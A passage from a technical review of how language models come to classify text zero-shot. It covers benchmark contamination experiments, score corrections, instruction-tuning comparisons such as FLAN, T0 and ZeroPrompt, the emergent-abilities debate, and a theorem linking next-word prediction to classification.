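These benchmarks test reasoning and programming. Two Python exercises are equivalent if one program solves both, but it is not obvious what would make two film reviews equivalent. If it is enough that both praise one thing and condemn the rest, a review that praises a film's images but calls it boring has thousands of equivalents. Under a definition that loose, equivalents of sentiment items must be far more common in ordinary text than equivalents of MuSR puzzles.

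Planted test examples would probably add little to a current model's score. Qwen2.5-7B gained less than one point on SST-2 from training on tens of thousands of labelled reviews, because its score was already close to the maximum. Gains should also be small when models classify news into broad topics such as sport and business.

Larger gains are likely where labels follow a codebook. In the rheumatology trials, a few labelled abstracts could teach a model that an injection into a joint counts as a non-drug treatment. This shallow generalisation would raise its accuracy on other abstracts from the same collection, but not on a collection whose coders had decided the opposite. Results on the abstracts selected for drug reviews also suggest such gains, since small models improved when the prompt included the reviewers' decisions on similar cases. A direct test would plant reworded texts labelled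 under one codebook in the training data, then measure accuracy on new texts under that codebook and under a different one.

### What later training does to planted material

Most planted items enter a model's training long before it ends. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and put five copies of two test sets, MBPP and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token run. Scores jumped when the models were trained on the planted items, then fell almost to the level of the same models trained without them.

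The advantage returned when the researchers trained the models further on clean examples of the same tasks. It was more than two points in nearly every case and never more than four. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, the advantage appeared only on the planted tests. After reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones, it also appeared on two related tests, HumanEval and GSMPlus.

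These differences are small given the size of the tests. With about 1,320 problems in GSM8K, the difference between two models near 50% accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.8 points if their errors are independent. The consistent direction across models is better evidence than any single gap. The GSMPlus result is also hard to interpret as general improvement because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, and a model that remembered the planted problems could have an advantage on the edited ones too. HumanEval is not derived from MBPP in this way.

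In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues added up to 3,162 copies of a competition mathematics test to the pretraining data of much smaller models. Ten copies made little difference to accuracy, while about 100 brought it close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero. Unlike Olmo 3 on MuSR, these models had memorised the solutions and learned no general method. They were probably too small to learn one, since they could solve almost no problems without the planted copies.

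Fine-tuning on the training problems improved these models' predictions of the test solutions when pretraining had included fewer than ten copies, but worsened those predictions when it had included more. This does not necessarily contradict Kocyigit and Yildirim, who planted only five copies.

A label may be easier to recall than a mathematical solution. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in classification the right option only has to be more probable than a few others, whereas a written solution must stay correct over many tokens. Weak memorization could therefore be enough to change a label but not to reproduce a solution. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that further training can erase the effect of planted answers on multiple-choice questions, which models also answer by choosing an option. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with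 questions planted 4 to 144 times. The effect grew with the number of copies and faded with further training, but it remained statistically significant for questions planted 144 times.

### Correcting a score with planted items

A developer can also plant a few test items on purpose, to learn what memorisation looks like in a particular model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (a different Wei from the FLAN paper), use such items to correct the score on the rest of a test. For each item i, their combined method estimates m_i, the probability that the item was in the training data, and c_i, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it. With y_i equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected accuracy is

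(1/n) Σ [m_i · c_i + (1 − m_i) · y_i].

Suppose a model labels a review correctly, but there is an 80% chance that the review was in its training data and a 60% chance that the model would have been right without having seen it. The label then counts as 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 of a correct answer.

m_i is estimated from the probability the model assigns to the item's words, which is converted into a probability of exposure using the planted items. c_i is estimated from another language model's confidence in the right answer, adjusted using items known to be clean.

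Wei and colleagues tested the method on pairs of models with 8 billion parameters, one trained with planted items and one without, so they knew the true clean score. Each simulated test had 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which were contaminated. The table shows the typical error of the estimated score in percentage points.

| Contaminated questions | No correction | Combined correction |
|---|---|---|
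| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy questions, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard questions, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when contamination is heavy and random. When the contaminated questions are easy, the correction makes the score much worse, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway. Sentiment tests may well have this problem, since strong models already get most reviews right.

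Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the estimate of exposure, and Wikipedia passages often worked as well as benchmark items. Estimating whether the model would have answered correctly without exposure took several hundred clean items, so achieving the error of 1.8 points requires much more data than the ten planted items. The experiments tested only exact copies, so they do not show whether the method can correct for reworded items.

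### When learning from similar items counts as generalisation

If planted items make a model better at other items, Wei and colleagues count the improvement as generalisation and deliberately do not correct for it. Spiesberger and colleagues treat much the same improvement as a reason to distrust benchmark scores.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, offer a way to decide between these views. They define contamination by its effect on scores, whatever its cause: a model is contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its result on a similar reference benchmark would predict, based on how other models do on both. In their example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so contamination accounts for 35 points.

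The choice of reference benchmark determines what counts as contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues consider the worst case to be a model that has memorised the wording of the items, which shows when its advantage disappears after they are reworded. They consider contamination by far the least severe when the advantage carries over to new items of the same kind but not to another benchmark for the same task. The MuSR result would belong to this last kind.

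This definition is sensible for someone choosing a model. A gain is a problem only when someone uses it to claim more than it supports, for instance by citing a high SST-2 score as evidence that a model can apply an unfamiliar codebook.

The definition is less useful for explaining zero-shot classification, because it compares models only with each other. If every model had trained on thousands of labelled reviews, none would count as contaminated. Dekoninck and colleagues note that web-scale training data probably contains examples of almost any task.

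Spiesberger and colleagues counter their own concern by suggesting that developers may not need models that generalise far if they can include every common task in training. This objection is strong for sentiment and news topics, because labelled examples are plentiful and new texts resemble old ones. It is much weaker for a codebook that a research team wrote last month, since no developer can have trained a model on examples of it.

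## Comparisons across model size and instruction tuning

Experiments with planted test items vary a model's training data but not its size. Researchers have also compared models of different sizes trained on the same text, and the same model before and after instruction tuning. These comparisons test more directly which part of training produces zero-shot classification, although most change more than one thing at a time.

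### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of text. Next-word loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Zero-shot accuracy rose almost as smoothly on some tasks but barely changed on others. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the sizes.

| | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 13B | 175B | Guessing |
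|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 66.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 91.0 | 50.0 |
| RTE (entailment, two labels) | 47.7 | 56.0 | 46.6 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 49.7 | 62.4 | 67.1 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 50.0 |
| CB (entailment, three labels) | 0.0 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 46.4 | 33.3 |
| ANLI, third round (entailment, three labels) | 33.6 | 33.4 | 35.3 | 34.4 | 34.5 | 33.3 |

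COPA is the best example of a task on which larger models do better. The model must choose which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of an event, so it compares two continuations of a text, which is close to what it learned in pretraining. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult entailment questions, a 1,400-fold increase in model size made almost no difference. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two sentences, as in entailment, paraphrase detection and WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in both sentences.

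Some of the low scores probably come from the answer format. Zero-shot accuracy on WiC was 0% at every size, although random guessing would get 50%, so the models must have failed to give answers that the scoring accepted. On BoolQ, the largest model did worse than always giving the most common answer, but it reached 77.5% when the prompt included examples.

The rise on RTE is also uncertain. The test has only 277 items, which gives a margin of error of nearly six points, and Brown and colleagues used a single prompt. Sanh, Webson and colleagues later tried ten prompts on a commercial version of GPT-3. The model scored 58.8% with the original prompt and a median of 53.0% with the other nine, which is close to guessing.

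Since all eight models trained on the same amount of text, the gains on COPA must come from size and the extra computation larger models need. The comparison can't show whether larger models classify better because they predict words better or because they remember more. A software bug had left some test material in the training text, and larger models may have made more use of it.

### Leaving out one kind of task

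Researchers can keep size and pretraining fixed by comparing tuned and untuned copies of the same model. In the held-out design, they tune one copy on all but one kind of task, then test both copies on the kind they left out.

Wei and colleagues applied this design strictly for FLAN. When they tested entailment, they removed both the entailment and the paraphrase detection datasets from the instruction-tuning data, because the two tasks are similar. The table shows accuracy in per cent for their 137-billion-parameter model. FLAN's scores are averages over several prompts.

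| | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| ANLI, first round (entailment) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| ANLI, second round (entailment) | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 |

On SST-2, five examples in the prompt raised the untuned model's accuracy from chance to 92.3%. The model could evidently judge sentiment before any instruction tuning, and tuning on other tasks let it do so from an instruction instead of examples. ANLI is better evidence that tuning adds something new, because tuning helped on ANLI, while examples did not help the untuned model. MRPC is weaker evidence than it appears, since about two-thirds of its sentence pairs are paraphrases and always answering "paraphrase" would score almost as well as FLAN.

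FLAN's prompts listed the possible answers, while the untuned model received prompts written for GPT-3. Wei and colleagues chose the GPT-3 prompts because the untuned model handled plain instructions badly, but some of FLAN's advantage may still come from the list of answers.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions themselves mattered by tuning a second copy of the model on the same data, with each instruction replaced by a tag naming the task and dataset. Averaged over four kinds of task, FLAN scored 55.2, and the tagged version scored 47.0 when it was also given tags in the test. But on entailment, the only one of the four that consists entirely of classification, the tagged version scored higher, with 60.2% to FLAN's 56.2%.

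That lead comes from CB, which has 56 items. Without CB, both versions average about 54%. Wei and colleagues conclude that natural instructions are crucial for unseen tasks. Their results support this for translation and question answering, but a short tag worked equally well for entailment. Practice at giving labels may have mattered more for entailment than practice at following instructions.

### Why tuning hurt some small models

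Wei and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, leaving out entailment, commonsense reasoning and general-knowledge questions. Tuning made the two largest models better at the omitted tasks and the three smaller ones worse. The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

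Results from Sanh and colleagues' model T0 cast doubt on any fixed size threshold. T0 has 11 billion parameters, and a version with 3 billion also improved on tasks left out of its tuning. The researchers divided 62 datasets into 12 kinds of task and left four kinds out of the tuning: entailment, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a text, and telling word senses apart. T0 did better than its untuned copy on all 11 test datasets. It also matched or beat the original GPT-3 models on nine of them, even though the largest GPT-3 model is 16 times its size.

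FLAN and T0 differ in their starting models and prompts as well as in size. T0 started from a model that had first been trained to fill in missing text, with one part of the network processing the prompt and another generating the answer. T0's prompts were also more varied, because 36 contributors wrote them and the researchers encouraged unusual wordings. T0's median accuracy rose on eight of the 11 datasets when the number of prompts per training dataset went from one to an average of 5.7, whereas Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from extra prompts for FLAN. Either difference could explain why tuning helped a small T0 and hurt a small FLAN, but neither group ran an experiment to separate their effects.

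T0 was worse than GPT-3 on the two remaining datasets. In one of them, HellaSwag, the model chooses the best continuation of a text. Removing the instruction from the prompt raised T0's median accuracy on HellaSwag from 33.7% to 57.9%. This fits the sentence-completion explanation, as FLAN's results on similar tasks did.

### Tuning on hundreds of tasks

For ZeroPrompt, Xu and colleagues collected 1,110 Chinese tasks, of which 80 were public. The rest were tasks from a company's analysis of sales conversations, such as deciding whether a salesperson had mentioned a discount. They tuned models of three sizes on some of the company's tasks and tested them on others. The table shows average AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

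| Model size | 100 tasks, 128 examples per class | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples per class | 800 tasks, 128 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The largest model led the smallest by 14.3 points with 100 tasks, but by only 2.1 points with 800. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding tasks can replace adding parameters, and they estimate that the smaller model needs a thirtieth of the training computation.

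The middle column shows how much of this comes from having more labelled examples of any kind. Replacing 100 tasks with 80 that had ten times as many examples per class raised the smallest model's score by 12 points. Spreading the same number of examples over 800 tasks added another 4.8. The variety of tasks helped, but the smallest model gained more from the quantity of labelled data.

### How different were the held-out tasks?

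Most of the company's test tasks belonged to the same six types as its training tasks, and many were yes/no questions about what someone had said in a sales call. A model trained on hundreds of such questions had already seen much the same kind of task, even though the test questions were new. Xu and colleagues also ran a version that left out two of the six types, and adding tasks still helped. On the public datasets, however, average performance didn't rise steadily as they added more of the company's tasks. They limit their conclusion to cases where training and test tasks are similar.

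The table gives their results on individual public datasets for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, before and after tuning on a mixture of tasks. The scores are micro-F1 for news and intent, and AUC for the others.

| Test dataset | Training datasets of the same type | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (CCFBDCI2020) | 4 | 27.5 | 80.5 |
| Intent (CATSLU) | 1 | 11.3 | 90.5 |
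| Sentence similarity (CHIP-STS) | 3 | 44.9 | 77.9 |
| Matching answers to questions (NLPCC-DBQA) | 0 | 51.7 | 62.6 |
| Paraphrase (PAWS-X) | 0 | 48.1 | 54.9 |
| Pronoun reference (CLUEWSC) | 0 | 44.1 | 48.0 |

Gains were usually large when the training data included another dataset of the same type, and small otherwise. But the score for sorting app descriptions into more than 100 categories rose from 1.7 to 26.1 with no dataset of that type in training, probably because the task resembles sorting news by topic. The entailment score reached only 46.2, even though the training data included one other entailment dataset.

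In another experiment, the researchers added types of training data one at a time and measured the score on news topics. Adding intent classification raised the score from 17 to 49. Tasks that compare two sentences lowered it by 7 points, while sentiment, summarisation and reading comprehension had little effect. Adding other news datasets at the end raised it from 50 to 81. Intents and news topics have little in common as subjects, so most of the gain from intent classification may have come from training the model to choose one category from a list, which both tasks require.

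FLAN's and T0's held-out tasks may also have been too similar to their training tasks. FLAN's training data for the entailment test still included BoolQ's yes/no questions about short passages. Rewriting each question as a statement would make it almost an entailment item. T0 was trained on paraphrase detection, which Wei and colleagues had left out of FLAN's training data for that test because they considered it too close to entailment. Sanh and colleagues grouped T0's datasets mainly by format rather than by the skill required, and they admit that the boundaries between tasks are fuzzy.

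These experiments therefore support the view that instruction tuning on labelled tasks helps a model with new tasks of a similar form, which is useful because most text classification tasks have the same form. They provide much less evidence that tuning teaches a model to apply categories unlike any in its training tasks.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

FLAN's results by size became part of a broader claim. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Accuracy stays near the level of guessing up to some model size and then rises well above that level, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models. The paper measures size mainly by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which was about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

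Wei, Tay and colleagues' examples of emergent abilities include classification, though with examples in the prompt. DeepMind's Gopher began to recognise toxic comments at about 7 billion parameters. WiC required a much larger model. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, then scored above chance. A task on which models score at chance at one size may therefore become possible at a larger one. Wei, Tay and colleagues also count instruction tuning as emergent, because it hurt FLAN at 8 billion parameters and helped at 68 billion, but they mention T0 as a counterexample.

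Interest in such jumps began with BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), BIG-Bench introduced "linearity", which measures how steadily a score improves with model size, and "breakthroughness", which measures how much it depends on passing a threshold.

In 2023, Schaeffer and others replied that the jumps come from the choice of metric. For example, if a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the share of perfect answers from 3% to 35%. The model improves gradually, but a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers shows a jump.

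Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that jumps also occur in classification, where an answer is a single label and cannot be partly correct. But accuracy still has a threshold there, because with two labels an answer counts as correct only when the model gives the correct label the higher probability. Suppose that three successively larger models give the correct label for a text probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. Their accuracy on that text is 0, 0 and 1. If many texts cross the threshold at about the same model size, accuracy on the whole test jumps too.

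Schaeffer's group recommended the Brier score instead, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities:

Brier score = Σ (p_k − y_k)²,

where p_k is the probability of label k, and y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. In the example, the score falls gradually from 0.72 to 0.52 to 0.48. Wei, Tay and colleagues had found something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while accuracy was still near guessing.

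The metric does not explain every jump, however. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, used the Brier score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and still found a sharp improvement at a certain size. The improvement was more gradual when they kept accuracy as the metric but compared the probabilities of the full answers as continuations of the question, instead of listing the options and asking for a letter. Small models strongly tend to choose the letter A, so part of the jump reflects learning to answer by letter.

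### Giving every model the same task training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that practice with such formats also explains why newer models score higher. They call this "training on the test task", a term that covers any use of knowledge about a test during training, even if no test item appears in the data. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and Llama 3's developers chose their mix of training text partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

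They compared 56 base (pretrained-only) models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The researchers could not remove earlier practice from models that had already had it, so they gave the same practice to all of them:

1. They collected training data for each kind of task. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems.
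2. They fine-tuned every model on this data for three passes, whatever it had seen before.
3. They tested all the models again.
4. They checked whether newer models still scored higher than older ones with the same pretraining computation.

For the last step, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy and C is pretraining computation, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at the guessing rate r until log C reaches the threshold c_e, and then rises at rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models. ε is random error.

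The table gives this advantage in percentage points. For the last two rows, the researchers created the advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models, then measured it by comparing the copies with the originals.

| | Before equal training | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
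| MMLU, fine-tuned copies against originals | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned copies against originals | 22.3 | 0.6 |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the extra training, and some that had scored at chance level improved by more than ten points. The last two rows show that task training can produce a gap about as large as the one between newer and older models, and that giving all models the same training removes it.

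ARC and HellaSwag help distinguish practice from memorisation. In their usual format, which compares the probabilities of full answers, the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options for the same questions and asked for a letter, the newer models led by more than 11 points. If these models had memorised the answers, they should have done better in both formats. A model trained on the questions in multiple-choice form might reproduce the answers only in that form, so the test does not exclude memorisation, but practice is the simpler explanation.

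Equal training also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2, while Pythia, an older family trained on a fixed collection of text, did no better than guessing at any size. Afterward, all three followed about the same curve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results on five harder benchmarks and for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

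### Sudden jumps after equal training

The researchers then tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. The table's middle column gives the pretraining computation at which MMLU accuracy begins to rise above guessing. The last column shows how well a steady rise with the logarithm of computation fits the scores, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Multiple-choice questions seen in fine-tuning | Computation where the rise begins | Fit of a steady rise (R²) |
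|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.632 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.804 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.913 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.950 |

After training on 64,000 questions, models' scores began to rise at about a twenty-third of the original computation, roughly that of a model with 410 million parameters instead of 6.9 billion. With the threshold this low, a steady rise accounted for nearly all the variation in scores. Many models that had looked incapable had therefore learned some of the answers but lacked training on this kind of test. This explanation does not require changing the metric. It also makes the term "emergent" less useful, because the size at which an ability appears depends on what else the model has trained on.

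### Consequences for the instruction-tuning and exposure explanations

The study supports the task form of the exposure explanation. Newer models did better largely because they had been trained more on the kind of test, which a search for copied test items would not have found. The study also supports part of the instruction-tuning explanation, since training on other datasets of the same kind produced large gains. The two explanations are nearly the same in these experiments, because labelled multiple-choice questions count as task contamination if a developer mixes them into pretraining and as instruction tuning if they come later.

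This complicates comparisons between base and tuned copies of recent models. A base model whose pretraining included instruction data has already had some of the training that tuning provides, so comparing it with its tuned copy will underestimate what labelled tasks contribute. For example, if the base models that Pecher and colleagues tested had already seen similar tasks, the total effect of labelled data could be larger than the 6 to 21% gain they found with full instructions.

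Small and large models still performed differently after equal training. On MMLU, an equation based almost entirely on pretraining computation explained 98.9% of the variation in the adjusted scores. We would not expect this if the ability came mainly from labelled tasks, as one version of the instruction-tuning explanation holds. ZeroPrompt seems to support that version, because its small model, trained on 800 tasks, nearly matched one 30 times larger. The most likely reason for the difference is that MMLU requires knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine, which a model acquires in pretraining, while recognising a discount in a sales call requires little knowledge and can be learned from labelled examples. Classifying sentiment is probably more like the sales-call task, which is consistent with Aarab's finding that size mattered less than design and tuning among small classifiers.

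Giving older and newer models the same fine-tuning can remove a gap between them whatever caused it, so the result does not prove that the newer models had trained on similar questions. The older models would also have caught up if the newer ones had learned to handle multiple-choice questions from better general text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that a causal reading needs further assumptions. In a 2024 version of the paper, they also point out that the method needs a lot of computation and task data, which may be expensive or unavailable, and that correcting for training on private data would be difficult.

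The other limit is that a model fine-tuned on 100,000 questions is no longer zero-shot, and neither main benchmark tests text classification. To adapt the method to classification, researchers could fine-tune base models of several sizes and ages on the same labelled sentiment and topic datasets, then test them on categories from an unpublished codebook. If newer models still did better, practice with ordinary classification could not be the whole reason.

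## What can be proved about next-word prediction and classification

Comparisons between trained models show that some classify better than others, but they don't explain why predicting words should help a model classify texts. Several groups have tried to prove that it does. Their theorems are precise about what a good next-word predictor must be able to do, but they depend on assumptions that real web text and prompts may not satisfy.

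### Sentiment as a completion task

Saunshi and colleagues begin with an imaginary perfect predictor, which gives the true probability p*(w) of every word w after every text. To classify a review, they add "This movie is" to the end and take the sign of a weighted sum of the next-word probabilities. If "good" has a probability of 0.30 and a weight of +2, and "bad" has a probability of 0.10 and a weight of −2, the sum is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Because the sum is positive, the classifier labels the review positive.

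The theorem measures errors by a loss such as the hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − y × score),

where y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. A positive review with a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6. A score of zero has a loss of 1, and a score with the wrong sign has a loss above 1. Since every error costs at least 1, the average loss can never be lower than the error rate.

Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, all between −B and B, gives the perfect predictor an average loss of at most τ. To interpret the two numbers, they divide the vocabulary into indicative words, such as "good" and "boring", and irrelevant ones, such as "a" and "very". They assume that someone who knows which indicative word comes next would learn nothing more about the sentiment from the review itself. They also assume that the indicative words have about the same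 total probability, α, after every review. An informal argument then gives

τ ≤ 4 × (error rate of the best possible classifier) and B = 1/α.

A task would therefore have τ = 0.05 and B = 2 if the best possible classifier misclassified 1.25% of reviews and half of the next-word probability went to indicative words. Half is a high estimate for "This movie is", which people often continue with "a", "not" or "so".

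### The theorem and its proof

A real model's probabilities p(w) differ from the true ones. Let ε be its average next-word loss on text like its training text, minus the loss of the perfect predictor. Let γ be the largest number, up to 1, for which every text in the task is at least γ times as frequent in the training text as in the task. If a tenth of the training text consists of reviews exactly like those in the test, γ is 0.1. The theorem is

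classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The left side is the lowest loss that any weights can achieve with the model's probabilities. The proof applies the weights that work for the perfect predictor to the model's probabilities, then bounds the resulting increase in loss in three steps.

1. Changing a score by some amount changes the hinge loss by at most that amount. The average increase in loss is therefore at most the average change in score, which is never more than the square root of the average squared change.
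2. That average covers the texts in the task, whereas ε is an average over the training text. Moving from one to the other multiplies the average squared change by at most 1/γ. The worst case occurs when the model makes all its prediction errors on the texts in the task.
3. The change in score for one text is at most B × Σ|p(w) − p*(w)|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this sum to √(2 × the model's excess loss on that text). The squared change is therefore at most 2B² times the excess loss, and the excess loss averages ε over the training text.

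To illustrate the third step, suppose the model gives "good" a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.30, and "bad" 0.15 instead of 0.10. The score falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The excess loss is about 0.014, so Pinsker's inequality limits the change in score to at most 2 × √0.028, or about 0.34.

### How much the bound guarantees

With τ = 0.05, B = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.33 when γ = 1, which guarantees that suitable weights misclassify no more than a third of the texts. With γ = 0.1, it is about 0.94. Random guessing between two labels gets half the texts wrong, so a bound of 94% is useless. The table shows how the bound changes when the training text contains fewer similar texts or when indicative words are rarer, with τ and ε unchanged.

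| Share of probability on indicative words | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (B = 2) | 0.33 | 0.94 | 9.0 |
| 5% (B = 20) | 2.9 | 9.0 | 89 |

A prompt raises the probability of indicative words, which lowers B and tightens the bound. Saunshi and colleagues suggest this may be why prompts help. But few reviews on the web end with an unfinished "This movie is", so adding the phrase also lowers γ, which loosens the bound. If a test review with its prompt could never occur in the training text, γ is effectively zero and the bound is infinite.

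Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter version, in which γ depends on where the model makes its errors. If the errors look random and unrelated to the text, the new coefficient is close to 1. This assumption is more reasonable than assuming that the model makes all its errors on film reviews. But nobody can check it directly for web text, or measure ε, because the true next-word probabilities are unknown.

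The bound is weak for rare words, which reflects a real problem with reading labels from probabilities. In the scoring example from an earlier section, "positive" had a probability of 0.004 and "negative" had 0.006. If the true probabilities are the other way round, the model chooses the wrong label, but the error adds only about 0.0008 to its next-word loss on that text. Lowering the loss therefore does little to put two improbable labels in the right order. With a prompt that makes both labels likely, confusing them adds more to the loss.

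### The test on GPT-2

Saunshi and colleagues checked whether real tasks are natural in this sense by testing the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, on film reviews from SST-2 and news articles from AG News. For each task they listed 14 words or symbols, such as ":)", "flawed" and "boring" for reviews and "politics", "market" and "technology" for news. They counted versions with and without a leading space, which gave up to about 30 probabilities per text. They then used labelled training texts to fit a linear classifier to these probabilities.

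The table compares its accuracy in per cent with that of classifiers fitted to other outputs of GPT-2. The prompts were "This movie is" and "This article is about".

| Input to the classifier | Sentiment | Sentiment, with prompt | News topic | News topic, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| About 30 word probabilities | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
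| 768 random mixtures of all word probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| GPT-2's 768 final-layer features | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

The probabilities of about 30 relevant words were far more useful than 768 random mixtures of the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Much of the information about sentiment and topic is therefore in the probabilities of these relevant words, as the sentence-completion explanation predicts.

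The prompts raised the accuracy of the 30-word classifiers by less than three points, which is surprisingly little if a finished review is mostly followed by words like "The". This is probably because a fitted classifier can give large weights to small differences between tiny probabilities. Comparing two raw probabilities doesn't allow such weighting, so that method may depend much more on the prompt.

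GPT-2's internal features did better than the word probabilities, and the theory does not fully explain why. A neural network calculates its probabilities for tens of thousands of words from a much shorter list of numbers, 768 in this model, so it usually cannot match the true distribution exactly, however long it trains. Saunshi and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem, which measures ε from the best model of the same form. This version applies to the average of the word vectors, weighted by the words' predicted probabilities. Classifiers fitted to this average reached 83.3% on sentiment and 84.6% on news, several points below those fitted to the final-layer features. The researchers leave this difference to future work.

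They also checked whether classification loss follows the square root in the formula. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on film and product reviews, saved versions during training, and plotted sentiment loss against next-word loss. A square-root curve fitted the points reasonably well, but it had three adjustable constants. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a different pattern would not have contradicted it. Training on reviews also makes γ much larger than it would be for general web text.

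### Why a prompt may still fail

All of these classifiers had weights fitted to labelled data, which for sentiment was 6,920 sentences. The experiment and the theorem therefore show that the model's predictions contain the information, but they do not show that a prompt will extract it.

The proof can be extended slightly towards zero-shot use, because its three steps work for any weights that someone fixes in advance. If a person chooses +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad" without looking at any labels, then

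loss with the model ≤ loss with the perfect predictor + √(2B²ε/γ),

with the same weights on both sides. The difficulty is the first term on the right, which takes the place of τ. Nothing guarantees that it is small. A perfect predictor of web text would give common label names higher probabilities than rare ones and divide probability among synonyms, because people write that way. With badly chosen label words it could be a poor zero-shot classifier, and further pretraining would not help.

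The choice of words made a difference even with fitted weights. A classifier using only the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after each film review reached 74.9% accuracy, and adding a short prompt raised this to 80.8%. With ":)" and ":(", accuracy was 78.7% without a prompt and 79.1% with one. People put smileys after a finished review, whereas "positive" needs a sentence that leads up to it.

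### Equal loss, different accuracy

An upper limit on classification loss also allows two models with the same next-word loss to classify differently. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports several such cases, especially among models whose loss was already close to the minimum. Models trained for longer did better on later tasks even after their loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. The paper's explanation is that standard training tends to find solutions that transfer well, a property the loss does not measure.

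Wu, Lee and Ge, in *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*, study mathematically when good pretraining performance carries over to downstream tasks. They find cases where it does not, even when the task depends on a simple function of the model's internal representation. Proving that it carries over therefore requires a further assumption about the representation or the task.

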